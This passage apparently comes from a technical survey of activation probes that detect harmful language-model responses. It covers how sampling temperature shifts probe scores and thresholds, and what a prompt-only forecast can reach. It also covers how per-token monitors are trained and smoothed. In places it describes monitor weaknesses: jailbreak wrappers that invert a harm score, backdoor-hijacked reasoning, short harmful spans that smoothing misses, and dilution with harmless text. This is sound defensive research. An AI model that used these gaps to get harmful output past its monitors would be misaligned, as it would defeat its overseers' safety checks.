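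Operators can remove much of temperature's effect on refusals without lowering the temperature. Howard and colleagues propose a method that begins each response greedily and checks whether the opening matches known refusals. If it does, the user gets the greedy refusal. Otherwise the system discards the greedy tokens and samples from the prompt as usual. The method raised the share of preserved refusals at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3% and added 2% to 4% to the typical response time for prompts that the model answers.

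### How the text changes when the verdict doesn't

Raising the temperature changed how the model worded its refusals much more than how often it refused. Howard and colleagues sampled responses from Qwen2.5-7B to harmful prompts that it had refused under greedy decoding. The share of samples that opened with a standard refusal phrase fell from 72.5% at temperature 1 to 47.3% at temperature 2, but coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. Most of the difference was refusals with less common wording, such as advice against the request.

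The researchers also measured how this affected the model's activations. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that describe an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They picked out features associated with refusals and recorded how often each was active in the first four response tokens. A feature's weights stay the same at every temperature, so this comes close to running a fixed probe, although it measures activity rather than classification accuracy.

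A refusal feature near the end of the network was active at 48.7% of these positions at temperature 1 and 41.4% at temperature 2. Another, in a middle-to-late layer, fell from 32.7% to 28.9%. Across refusal features that were active often enough to compare, the median change was a drop of 3.9 percentage points, while unrelated control features rose by 0.3 points.

The drop came from responses that departed from the greedy wording. At temperature 2, 57% of samples repeated the first four greedy tokens and had the same feature activity as the greedy response. Another 19% opened with a recognised refusal in different words. In those, the late feature was active at 26.3% of positions, compared with 56.1% where the wording was unchanged. A probe that relied on this feature would give quite different scores to two responses that both refuse.

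How much this matters depends on how a monitor combines its readings across tokens. The late feature was active at least once in about 79% of responses at every temperature, so a monitor that flags a response if the feature is active on any token would have been affected less than one that averages over tokens.

In the same experiment, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the within-prompt share of the variance in a feature's peak activation by a median of 0.18 for refusal features and 0.21 for controls. Higher temperature therefore made features in general, not just refusal features, depend more on the particular sample.

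### When an old threshold stops fitting

A shift in scores can make a threshold less accurate even if the probe ranks responses as well as before. Suppose that at temperature 1 the scores of harmless responses follow a bell curve, and those of harmful responses follow an equally wide curve centred 3.6 standard deviations higher. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless centre then gives a 1% false alarm rate and a 90% true positive rate, as in the "Sorry" and "Sure" example.

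Suppose the more unusual text at temperature 1.5 raises every score by half a standard deviation. AUROC is unchanged because both score distributions shift by the same amount, but the old threshold now flags 3.4% of harmless responses and 96% of harmful ones. Precision is 79% instead of the 92% in the table. This is slightly lower than at temperature 1, even though harmful responses are much more common at 1.5. Choosing a new threshold on responses sampled at temperature 1.5 would restore the original rates, and would be necessary to restore any formal guarantee attached to the old threshold.

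### Detectors tested at several temperatures

A brief literature search found no experiment that trained a probe on residual-stream activations once and then tested it, with its weights and threshold fixed, on text sampled at several temperatures. The available temperature sweeps either use other signals or readjust the detector at each setting.

The clearest gain at higher temperatures appears in a test of hallucination detectors, *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. For every token, its main detector computes the average attention that token receives from later tokens minus the attention the token gives itself. A logistic regression then uses the largest of these values from every attention head to predict whether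 an answer is wrong.

In one experiment, researchers had Llama-3.1-8B answer TriviaQA questions at several temperatures. Higher temperatures tend to produce more wrong answers, so at each setting they drew 1,000 hallucinated and 1,000 correct answers, trained new detectors on them, and repeated this ten times. AUROC rose with temperature for every detector.

Balancing the classes keeps the base rate from affecting this result, and AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the gain must come from the answers themselves and the attention patterns they produce. But the experiment trained a new detector for each temperature, so it shows that wrong answers sampled at high temperature are easier to learn to recognise, not that a detector trained at temperature 0.1 would work better at temperature 1.

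Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, found roughly stable performance followed by a decline. They studied models that an attacker had secretly trained to reason towards a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contains a certain mark. Their detector, InertiaGuard, uses output probabilities rather than activations. For each stretch of reasoning, it compares the total uncertainty of the model's next-token probabilities with how far the model's preferred answer moved. Honest reasoning usually passes through uncertain tokens before the answer changes, whereas a hijacked chain can overturn a confident answer with almost no uncertainty.

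The temperature test covered four attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two sets of image questions, A-OKVQA and MathVista. The researchers sampled one response per question at temperatures 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2, with top-p fixed at 0.95. At each temperature they reset the detector's threshold on 50 clean responses, aiming for a 5% false alarm rate. Under greedy decoding, the detector caught an average of 99% of hijacked responses on A-OKVQA and about 90% on MathVista. Detection rates stayed close to those levels up to temperature 1, with more variation on MathVista. At 1.2 the detection rate on MathVista fell more clearly, and the model's accuracy on clean images fell too.

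False alarms stayed near the 5% target throughout, as expected when the threshold is reset at each temperature. The sweep therefore can't show how the detector would have performed with a threshold set at a different temperature. Resetting the threshold can't fully correct for temperature, because hijacked and clean responses were harder to tell apart at 1.2.

In their prompt-injection study, Yu and colleagues tested an intervention on the residual stream rather than a detector. They estimated the direction in which activations differ when the model treats a passage as an instruction rather than as data, then reduced activations along that direction at layer 24. Attack success fell from 46.0% to 26.0% under greedy decoding, from 48.4% to 27.5% at temperature 0.3 and from 52.1% to 29.8% at temperature 0.7, a relative reduction of about 43% each time. In all three cases, the edit worked best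 at layer 24 and began to have a strong effect in the same range of layers.

This is encouraging for a probe that reads the same direction, but the test may have been easy. In the paper's controlled experiments, the edits generally act on the last input token before the model chooses an action. If the sampled runs also used that position, the model had not yet sampled any tokens, so the activation was the same at every temperature. The top-p setting also changed, from 0.90 at temperature 0.3 to 0.95 at 0.7, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of temperature.

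### Why detection might get easier or harder

Detection may be easier at higher temperatures partly because they add a different kind of error. At temperature 0.1, a wrong answer is usually the one the model rates as most likely. At temperature 1, some wrong answers occur because the model happens to sample a low-probability token on a question it would normally get right. The model then processes that token, and its later activations may reflect the conflict with what it would otherwise have written. Binkowski and colleagues also suggest that hallucinations at higher temperatures may have different characteristics, but they did not test this explanation.

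Raising the temperature does not help every hallucination detector. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that measure disagreement among several sampled answers, and others that use token probabilities. Measuring disagreement can't catch an error when all the answers have the same wrong meaning, which happened less often at higher temperatures. Yet AUROC did not improve consistently as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.2, and the best temperature depended on the dataset. The extra variety can show that a model is unsure, but it can also consist of differences unrelated to whether the answer is true.

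Incoherent text makes detection harder. Developers seldom train probes on it, so a probe's scores on it are hard to predict, and the refusal features show that a change of wording alone can halve a relevant signal. Incoherent text also makes accuracy harder to measure. Howard and colleagues counted degenerate responses separately because the models that label refusals are unreliable on them. Wrong labels can lower a probe's measured accuracy even when the probe is working as well as before.

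Temperature could also affect how early a monitor can predict a response's outcome. *Blink of an eye* (2025) examined critical windows, short stretches of text in which a response commits to one outcome. These windows can't occur under greedy decoding, where there is only one outcome, or at infinite temperature, where every token is equally likely. Between these extremes, their frequency and length had no clear relation to temperature across three models.

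### What a direct test would involve

A direct test would run the same prompts at several temperatures, with top-k and top-p held constant, and score the responses with one trained probe at a fixed threshold. Reporting the share of harmful responses, the AUROC and the two error rates at that threshold would separate the three effects. Repeating the measurement with a new threshold at each temperature would show how much of any loss in accuracy comes from keeping the threshold fixed. Labelling the responses would take the most effort, since computing the scores only requires running the responses through the model again.

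For short responses, an operator can estimate the result at a new temperature $T'$ from responses it has already sampled at $T$. The probe's score for a given text is the same at both, so only the frequency of each text needs correcting, with the weight

$$w(y) = \frac{P_{T'}(y \mid x)}{P_T(y \mid x)}$$

In the two-token example, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 gives every "Sure" response a weight of 2.5 and every "Sorry" response a weight of 0.92. The method fails if truncation at the old setting removed texts that the new setting allows, because no sample represents them. It also becomes unreliable for long responses, because their weights are products of hundreds of ratios and a few samples can dominate the estimate. Sampling new responses is safer in that case.

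## What the prompt reveals before any token is sampled

A probe that reads activations at the last prompt token gives a prompt nearly the same score in every run, whatever response the model then writes. If the prompt leads to a harmful answer in some runs and a refusal in others, the probe will misclassify some of those runs at any threshold.

### The probability of a harmful continuation

A prompt can reveal how likely a harmful response is, but not whether the next one will be harmful. For a prompt $x$, that likelihood is the total probability of all the harmful responses:

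$$q(x) = \sum_{y:\,J(x,y)=1} P_T(y \mid x)$$

Here $J(x,y)$ is 1 if a judge, usually another model, labels response $y$ harmful. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) define this sum for continuations of a fixed length under the model's own probabilities and call it harmful reachability. Using $P_T$ makes the sum depend on the temperature too. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term elicitation probability for the chance that a sampled output shows a given behaviour. They found many queries where this probability was below 1% but not zero.

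Researchers estimate $q$ by sampling because there are far too many possible responses to sum over. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled 100 responses per prompt at each temperature. About 5.5% of responses failed at temperature 0, and the rate rose modestly at higher temperatures. Even 100 samples give only a rough estimate for a single prompt. If the true $q$ is 0.3, the estimate will usually fall between 0.21 and 0.39. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) notes that dozens to hundreds of extra runs per input are impractical for decisions in a live system. A probe that could estimate $q$ from the prompt would make those runs unnecessary.

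### The ceiling on a prompt-only detector

Suppose half of all prompts are risky and lead to a harmful response 30% of the time, while the other half are safe and never do. A perfect prompt-only detector gives every risky prompt the same high score and every safe prompt the same low score. Out of 10,000 responses to different prompts, 1,500 are harmful, all from risky prompts. Of the 8,500 harmless responses, 5,000 come from safe prompts and 3,500 from risky ones.

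A random harmful response therefore outscores a random harmless one with probability 5,000/8,500, or 58.8%. In the remaining 41.2% of pairs, both responses come from risky prompts and have the same score. AUROC counts a tie as half, so

$$\text{AUROC} = 0.588 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.412 \approx 0.79$$

More training data or a more complex probe can't raise this figure, because the sampler decides which 30% of the responses turn out harmful.

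For any other mix of prompts, the best a detector can do is to rank them by $q$. Its AUROC on individual responses is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{E\,|q(X) - q(X')|}{4\,\bar{q}\,(1-\bar{q})}$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two prompts picked at random and $\bar{q}$ is the average of $q$ over all prompts. In the example, the average difference and $\bar{q}$ are both 0.15, which again gives 0.79. If every prompt has the same $q$, as in the "Sorry" and "Sure" example, the ceiling is 0.5 and a prompt-only detector can't beat chance.

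Under greedy decoding, each prompt has one outcome, apart from rounding effects, so every $q$ is 0 or 1 and the ceiling is 1. A probe tested only on greedy responses may therefore reach an AUROC that no prompt-only probe could reach on sampled responses.

The ceiling applies to forecasts of individual responses. It doesn't limit how accurately a probe can estimate $q$, and researchers can check that estimate against rates measured over many samples.

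### How well probes forecast the outcome

In the most direct comparison of greedy and sampled outcomes, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* trained probes on activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether a model would solve a math problem, either with greedy decoding or by majority vote over five sampled answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average AUROC was 0.84 for greedy outcomes and 0.76 for majority votes. The paper suggests that greedy outcomes are easier to predict because they are less noisy.

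The evidence for that is weak. Most of the gap comes from a set of 30 competition problems, and the model solved only two of them under greedy decoding. On a set of 5,000 problems, the two figures were 0.837 and 0.838, and another model showed a large gap in the opposite direction. A majority vote also averages out much of the sampling noise, so this comparison doesn't test how predictable a single sampled answer is.

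Forecasts seem to get worse when the model reasons for longer. On about 3,000 problems from school competitions, the AUROC of forecasts for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.79 at low reasoning effort to 0.69 at high effort, even though the model solved more of the problems. One possible reason is that more of the computation that determines the answer happens after the prompt.

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained a linear probe to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would refuse a prompt, based on its activations at the last prompt token. The probe abstained when its confidence was below a cut-off, which they set at the lowest confidence that gave at least 90% accuracy on validation data. On WildJailbreak, a mix of malicious and harmless prompts, the probe made a prediction for 83% of prompts and was right on more than 90% of those. It was slightly less accurate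 when the model's output was longer.

Ashok and May had instructed the model to refuse malicious requests, so a probe that only recognised malice could predict many of the refusals. This result therefore doesn't show that the probe can tell which malicious prompts will succeed.

### Harmful requests and harmful responses

A request is harmful because of what the user asks for, and that is fixed before generation. A response is harmful only if the model provides it. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, therefore trained two small neural networks and multiplied their outputs:

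$$p(\text{harmful response}) = p(\text{harmful request}) \times p(\text{model complies})$$

The formula assumes that a harmless request never gets a harmful response. The combined probe had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate) above 85% when applied to the last prompt token's activations in the final layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A single probe trained directly to predict whether the response would be harmful scored at least 4 points lower.

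The researchers then let the model write a few tokens before reading its activations. The compliance probe improved, but the request probe became much worse. They attribute this to the new tokens adding noise to information about the request. It worked best to judge the request at the prompt and compliance a few tokens later. With three tokens, F1 rose above 90%, and further tokens added little. So at least part of what the prompt leaves open can be read from the activations very early in the response.

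The combined probe was generally less accurate on the kinds of harmful request that the model complied with more often. Han and colleagues' explanation is that some requests are deceptive, so both the probe and the model fail to recognise them as harmful. If they are right, a monitor of harmful intent will tend to miss the harmful requests that the model complies with.

### Scores that detect intent but misrank outcomes

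Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem directly in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and wrote each in two versions, one plain and one wrapped in text meant to get past the model's safeguards. They spread five types of wrapper evenly over the harmful and harmless requests, so the presence of a wrapper did not indicate whether a request was harmful.

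Their main score uses attention rather than residual-stream activations. They inserted three learned vectors near the start of the prompt and measured how strongly the last prompt token attended to them. A classifier trained on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts from another dataset turned these measurements into a harmfulness score. Llama-3.1-8B then answered the original prompts greedily, without the inserted vectors, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled the responses.

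Wrapping harmful requests raised the share that got a harmful response from 5% to 27%, but it made the requests score as less harmful.

| What the score has to separate | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Harmful from harmless requests, plain | 0.936 |
| Harmful from harmless requests, wrapped | 0.803 |
| Successful from failed attacks, wrapped harmful requests | 0.220 |
| The same, with a classifier trained on outcomes | 0.930 |

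An AUROC of 0.220 is well below chance. In 78% of pairs of one successful and one failed attack, the failed attack had the higher score. At a threshold that flagged 5.7% of harmless prompts, the filter blocked 42.5% of the attacks that would have failed anyway but only 14.8% (4 of 27) of those that would have succeeded. The filter still helped, stopping about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking with the same false positive rate.

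The prompt contained information about the outcome. A classifier trained on outcomes instead of intent scored 0.930 using the same kind of measurements, and 0.875 on a type of wrapper it hadn't seen in training. On 350 WildJailbreak prompts, it scored 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used word frequencies. These outcomes came from greedy decoding, where the highest achievable score is 1, so the 0.930 may not carry over to sampled responses.

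Sampling doesn't explain why the intent score misranked outcomes. When the researchers drew five responses per prompt at temperature 1, the score's AUROC stayed between 0.202 and 0.252 under three definitions of success. Four other internal scores also stayed below chance, including one based on each layer's preference for refusal words over affirmative ones.

This is probably because the model refuses the requests it recognises most clearly as harmful, so among harmful requests a high score would go with refusal. Luo and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, that wrapping weakens the features that signal harm and separately changes how the model decides whether to comply. Reversing the score wouldn't solve the problem, because harmless requests would then look the most dangerous.

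The main result relies on only 27 successes and on automated judges. A second judge found 14 of those 27 responses harmful, but the AUROC was again 0.220. The pattern was equally strong for Qwen2.5-7B, though with only 10 successes, while the score for Mistral-7B was near chance. Mistral already complied with 68% of the plain harmful requests, so wrapping them hardly changed its behaviour.

### Reading a choice just before the answer

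In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether activations at the end of the prompt also contain information about the option the model doesn't take. The prompts described small networks of states with rewards at the end of some routes, and Gemma-4-31B had to choose the first step, A or B. Sion read activations at the last token before the answer. In exploratory tests, linear probes identified the coming choice with 97% to 100% accuracy, depending on the layer.

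That accuracy is less surprising than it looks, because Sion defined the choice as whichever of A and B had the higher logit at that position, and the last layer's activation completely determined which letter that was. A sampler at temperature 1 could still have drawn the other letter.

Reading the rejected route was much harder. Sion's first probe had to identify a state on that route in both networks in a related pair. It succeeded in 2.0% of 293 pairs, while a baseline using simple features of the text and the model's choice succeeded in 19.5%. A later probe did better on development data, but it could have done so by elimination. Each network had only two possible states at the relevant depth, so a probe could identify the one on the chosen route and pick the other.

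Sion then built pairs of networks without this shortcut. The rejected branch contained two possible continuations, and the networks in a pair differed in which continuation led to a reward. The model's choice, the candidate labels and the activations at those labels were the same in both. A probe using only these would give the same answer for both networks, which would be right for only one of them. A probe could exceed 50% accuracy only by using information from the activation just before the answer.

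The probe reached 52.1%, which was not significantly above chance ($p = 0.18$). Two control tests showed that it could read other parts of the network. It identified the first state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates 88.6% of the time, and the chosen route's continuation 75.6% of the time. An earlier version had failed the first control, so Sion treated that version's chance-level result on the rejected route as inconclusive.

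Because of the controls, the negative result is evidence about this probe at this layer, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the information. The experiment could also have missed a small effect. It is still a reason not to assume that a monitor's probe can describe alternative responses just because it can forecast the likely one. The last prompt activation determines the probability of every possible first token, but those probabilities don't show how the response would continue after each one.

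### Screening prompts and checking responses

Prompt screening is most useful when users can retry the same prompt, because blocking a risky prompt prevents every attempt. A low score on one harmless response doesn't protect against a harmful one on the next attempt.

Blocking a prompt also blocks its harmless responses. The next table uses the 10,000 responses from the ceiling example. It assumes a perfect prompt detector and a response monitor that flags 90% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones, whatever the prompt.

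| Method | Harmful responses flagged, of 1,500 | Harmless responses flagged, of 8,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Block every risky prompt | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Monitor every response | 1,350 | 85 |
| Monitor only responses to risky prompts | 1,350 | 35 |

In this example, using the prompt score to decide which responses to monitor removes more than half of the false alarms without missing any more harm. Real prompt probes are much less accurate than the example assumes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful, and a threshold set on one dataset didn't transfer to another. Responses to any risky prompts the screen misses also go unmonitored, so an operator would need to set the prompt threshold low. Even a perfect screen can't separate the 1,500 harmful responses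 from the 3,500 harmless ones to the same kind of prompt, because telling them apart requires reading the sampled tokens.

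## Training a detector that scores every token

A monitor that runs during generation has to score unfinished text, but its training labels usually cover finished exchanges. A judge reads a request and the complete response and labels the pair harmful or harmless, without marking where any harm begins. The simplest training method gives every token the label of its exchange, but this works badly on openings that harmful and harmless responses share.

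### Two responses with the same opening

Suppose two responses to the same prompt share their first 50 tokens, all harmless, and then one gives dangerous instructions while the other doesn't. The probe gives the shared tokens the same scores in both responses, but every token in the dangerous response is labeled 1 and every token in the other is labeled 0.

Developers usually train probes with binary cross-entropy. For a token with score $s$, this loss is $-\log s$ if the label is 1 and $-\log(1-s)$ if it is 0. The total for a shared token is therefore

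$$-\log s - \log(1-s)$$

which is smallest at $s = 0.5$. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is the wrong score for a detector to learn, because the opening contains no harm. Any threshold of 0.5 or lower would stop both responses before they part.

Cross-entropy training moves an opening's score toward the fraction of training responses with that opening that are harmful. If one in ten is harmful, the score would be near 0.1. The score is therefore a forecast of how a response will end, and it depends on the decoding rule used to generate the training text. If developers sampled that text at a temperature where the model refuses less often, the same opening would get a higher score.

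### Weighting the loss toward high scores

The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* keeps exchange-level labels but changes how much each token counts. At each position, it joins the activations from all $L$ layers into one long vector and computes a logit, which is the linear probe's output before the sigmoid:

$$z_t = w \cdot [h_t^{(1)}; h_t^{(2)}; \dots; h_t^{(L)}] + b$$

During training, the probe replaces each logit with the mean of the latest 16:

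$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

The smoothed logit is an average over a 16-token window, so one odd token can shift it by only a sixteenth of the jump in that token's own logit. Training skips the first 15 positions, which don't have a full window, unless the whole exchange is shorter than 16 tokens.

The loss for an exchange with label $y$ is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy $\ell$ at each position. The weights are a softmax of the smoothed logits:

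$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \alpha_t \, \ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(\bar z_u/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$ is also called a temperature, but it is unrelated to sampling text. When $\tau$ is near 0, only the highest-scoring position counts, and when it is very large, all positions count equally. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

The next table applies the formula to an exchange with five smoothed logits.

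| Smoothed logit | Score | Weight | Loss if harmful | Loss if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.006 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.118 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.873 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Plain average | | | 1.91 | 0.91 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.10 | 2.82 |

If the exchange is harmful, the first three positions are its harmless opening. A plain average gives a loss of 1.91, and 96% of that comes from the opening, so training would mostly raise the opening's scores. With the weights, the loss is 0.10, of which the opening contributes 0.02. If the exchange is harmless, the last two positions are false positives, and the weights raise the loss from 0.91 to 2.82. Cunningham and colleagues wanted this asymmetry because a single false alarm is enough to cut off a harmless response. Weighting by the logit's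 absolute value would put more than half the weight on the −4 and penalise the probe for correctly giving the opening low scores.

A harmless response might have the same opening, with logits −4, −3 and −2, and continue at −3 and −3. Because none of its tokens has a high score, the second token gets a weight of 0.16, compared with 0.002 in the harmful exchange. If training treats the weights as fixed, the size of the cross-entropy gradient on each logit is the token's weight times the gap between its predicted probability and its label. The second token's logit then gets an upward push of 0.002 from the harmful exchange and a downward push of 0.008 from the harmless one. Under a plain average, the upward push would be 0.19 and the downward push 0.009. The weighting therefore lets the shared opening keep its low score.

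While the model is writing, the probe uses an exponential moving average instead of the 16-token mean:

$$\hat z_t = \gamma z_t + (1-\gamma)\,\hat z_{t-1}$$

The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the newest logit gets. This moving average is easier to run because the server stores one number per response rather than the last 16 logits. Cunningham and colleagues did not try it in training, so the smoothing differs slightly between training and use.

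### Tests of the training method

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on activations from Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which red-teamers, people hired to find ways around safeguards, had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers' exchanges had been used to train classifiers. For each version of the probe, the researchers set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured how often attacks still succeeded.

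When the probe used all layers, the attack success rate was about 1.4%, and every version with fewer layers did worse. The attack success rate was highest without smoothing or weighting, lower with either one, and lowest with both. A window of around 16 tokens worked best. The full probe did better than the smaller of two fine-tuned language-model classifiers and almost as well as the larger, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

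The researchers also tried a loss based on the cumulative maximum, the highest score so far. It suits a monitor that permanently stops a response at the first alarm, but only the highest-scoring position receives any training signal, which can make training difficult. They tried to fix this by phasing the maximum in gradually, but the softmax weighting performed better than both versions.

*TRACE* (2026) describes another detector whose risk can only rise. It gives each token a hazard $q_i$ and combines them into

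$$R_t = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{t} (1 - q_i)$$

Training compares the risk at the last token with the response's label, so it needs no labels for individual tokens. But small hazards accumulate, so a hazard of 0.001 per token raises the risk to 63% after 1,000 tokens, even if nothing harmful happens. And because no label marks where harm begins, it may not begin at the token where the risk crosses a threshold.

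In *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group tested Anthropic's loss on another model, Ling-3.0-flash. They trained detectors on its activations with the same data and architecture but different losses. Compared with a plain average over tokens, Anthropic's loss raised the average F1 score on whole responses from 0.854 to 0.865. The benefit was larger for locating the harm within a response, where AUROC for individual tokens rose from 0.923 to 0.948. This token-level measure counts the harmless opening of a harmful response as harmless.

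The Ant Group researchers worried that an untrained probe's highest scores are arbitrary, so weighting by them could amplify noise early in training. Their own loss starts close to a plain average and strengthens the weighting as the scores spread out. It raised F1 further, to 0.873, but token AUROC stayed at 0.948, so any early noise did little harm to localisation in this test.

### The cost of smoothing

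Smoothing helps prevent false alarms from isolated spikes, but it delays the alarm and can make the detector miss a short harmful passage. Suppose a probe gives harmless tokens a logit of −4 and harmful tokens a logit of 4, and the threshold is 0. Without smoothing, the first harmful token would raise an alarm. The next table shows the highest smoothed logit during harmful passages of different lengths, each following a long harmless stretch.

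| Harmful tokens | 16-token mean | Moving average, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.5 | −3.2 |
| 5 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The 16-token mean reaches the threshold at the eighth harmful token and the moving average at the seventh. Neither raises an alarm for a five-token passage, which is long enough for a chemical's name or a quantity. Each of the five tokens would need a logit of at least 8.8 to raise an alarm under the mean, or 5.8 under the moving average. If the harmless text before the passage had logits of −10 instead of −4, the moving average would take 12 harmful tokens to reach the threshold.

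The tests on red-team exchanges couldn't detect this delay because they counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised a flag at any point, even after most of the harmful text. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the attack success rate.

The best amount of smoothing also varied between studies. Alfano and colleagues used validation data to choose between no smoothing and a four-token mean. No smoothing worked better for the Iris Cyber Probe, which already has a memory of earlier tokens, but also for a neural-network probe without one. They didn't try longer windows. Their training labels were more precise, which may leave fewer spurious spikes for smoothing to remove.

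### Requiring several windows to agree

Even with smoothing, a few alarming words can dominate the softmax weights. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that this causes false alarms when scientists use the vocabulary of dangerous biology or chemistry for ordinary work. Their objective, published in April 2026, keeps the 16-token means but averages the $K$ highest ones into a single logit for the exchange:

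$$z_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{t \in \text{top } K} \bar z_t$$

Training then applies cross-entropy once per exchange, to the average of its $K$ highest smoothed logits, with $K = 8$. This average can rank exchanges differently from the maximum. With $K = 3$, for example, an exchange whose highest smoothed logits are 6, −2 and −2 has an average of 0.67, while one with 2, 2 and 2 has an average of 2. The maximum ranks the first exchange higher, but the average ranks the second higher.

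The requirement is weaker than it sounds because the windows overlap. By the formula, one extreme token raises the scores of all 16 windows that contain it, so the eight highest windows may score high because of the same token.

A second term penalises uneven scores in harmless exchanges. It is a weighted variance of the smoothed logits:

$$V = \frac{\sum_t p_t (\bar z_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad p_t = \sigma(\bar z_t / 2)$$

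Here $\mu$ is the mean of the logits under the same weights $p_t$, which are larger for higher logits. An exchange with logits −4, −4, 3 and −4 has a variance of about 10.4, while one with −2.25 throughout has the same unweighted mean but zero variance. He and colleagues multiply the variance by 0.01, so the first exchange adds about 0.10 to the loss. They leave harmful exchanges out of the penalty because harm can appear in separate places, such as a request and a later elaboration. Including them in the penalty lowered accuracy on chemistry tests for all three models.

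The next table shows results on two biology test sets. The measure is log-space AUROC in percent, which emphasises low false positive rates.

| Training objective | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted loss | 65.4 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| Average of top 8 windows | 78.8 | 77.7 | 82.9 |
| Top 8 windows and variance penalty | 82.2 | 80.5 | 84.6 |

Most of the improvement came from averaging the top windows, and it was concentrated in one of the two test sets, the researchers' own biology conversations. For Qwen3-8B, the two-set averages imply that the score on that set rose from about 35 to 67, while the score on red-team attacks mixed with harmless WildChat conversations rose from 86.7 to 94.1. The old objective did unusually badly on the biology set. With Gemma, a simpler probe that pools the whole exchange scored 73.1 on that set, against 74.0 for the new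 objective.

Gains elsewhere were smaller. The full objective beat the softmax-weighted loss by 1.7 to 2.8 points on chemistry and by about 1 point or less on general high-stakes conversations. The general conversations averaged about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the weapons-related ones, so they had less text in which sustained evidence could appear.

He and colleagues also tested for keyword errors, using 448 clearly innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and typo corrections, written around 64 alarming biological terms. Every probe and a fine-tuned language-model classifier did worse on these prompts than on the main biology tests. The new objective still beat the old one by 1.5 points of AUROC on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen. Most of the probes also wrongly flagged players asking for strategy advice in *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. In long expert discussions, technical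 vocabulary can keep the score high across many windows, so requiring agreement between windows doesn't help. The researchers warn that an attacker could exploit the objective to evade detection by diluting the evidence with harmless text.

On chemistry, the choice of activations mattered more than the choice of training objective. Detectors that read the output of each layer's small network, before the model adds it to the residual stream, scored 6.6 to 12 points higher in log-space AUROC than detectors that read the residual stream.

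For the moving average, He and colleagues tried values of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7. The lowest value, which smooths the most, worked best for both objectives. This comparison also measured accuracy over whole exchanges, so it did not penalize late alarms.

### Labels for parts of a conversation

Developers can also reduce the labelling problem by labelling smaller pieces of text. Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide each conversation into chunks, then had another judge label each chunk using the conversation before it as context. If the judge's answers were inconclusive, they left the chunk unlabelled but kept it in the training text as context. They applied the softmax-weighted loss separately within each chunk.

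To measure the benefit, they trained pairs of otherwise identical probes at three learning rates, one probe on chunk labels and the other on a single label per conversation. The scores below are the rescaled AUROC for false positive rates up to 10%.

| What the probe has to find | Chunk labels | Conversation labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.89–0.90 | 0.60–0.65 |
| Harmful assistance | 0.84–0.86 | 0.61–0.62 |
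| Conversations containing harm | 0.94–0.95 | 0.95–0.96 |

When trained on conversation labels, the probe could tell which conversations contained harm but was poor at locating it within them. The softmax weighting therefore didn't solve the labelling problem in this test, although it had clearly improved localisation for the Ant Group researchers. A likely reason is the length of the conversations. The median training conversation here had 18,600 tokens, and conversations often contained several requests and actions, so one label gave very little information about any particular passage.

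Chunk labels also made it possible to check the timing of alarms. In 2,828 harmful test conversations, the Iris Cyber Probe's first flag came within the first harmful chunk in 1,586 cases, before it in 279 and after it in 795. The probe never flagged the other 168. It kept improving with more labelled data, up to about a million chunks. Cunningham and colleagues saw no benefit from using more than a quarter of their exchanges, but their probe was linear and had coarser labels.

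### Labels for single tokens

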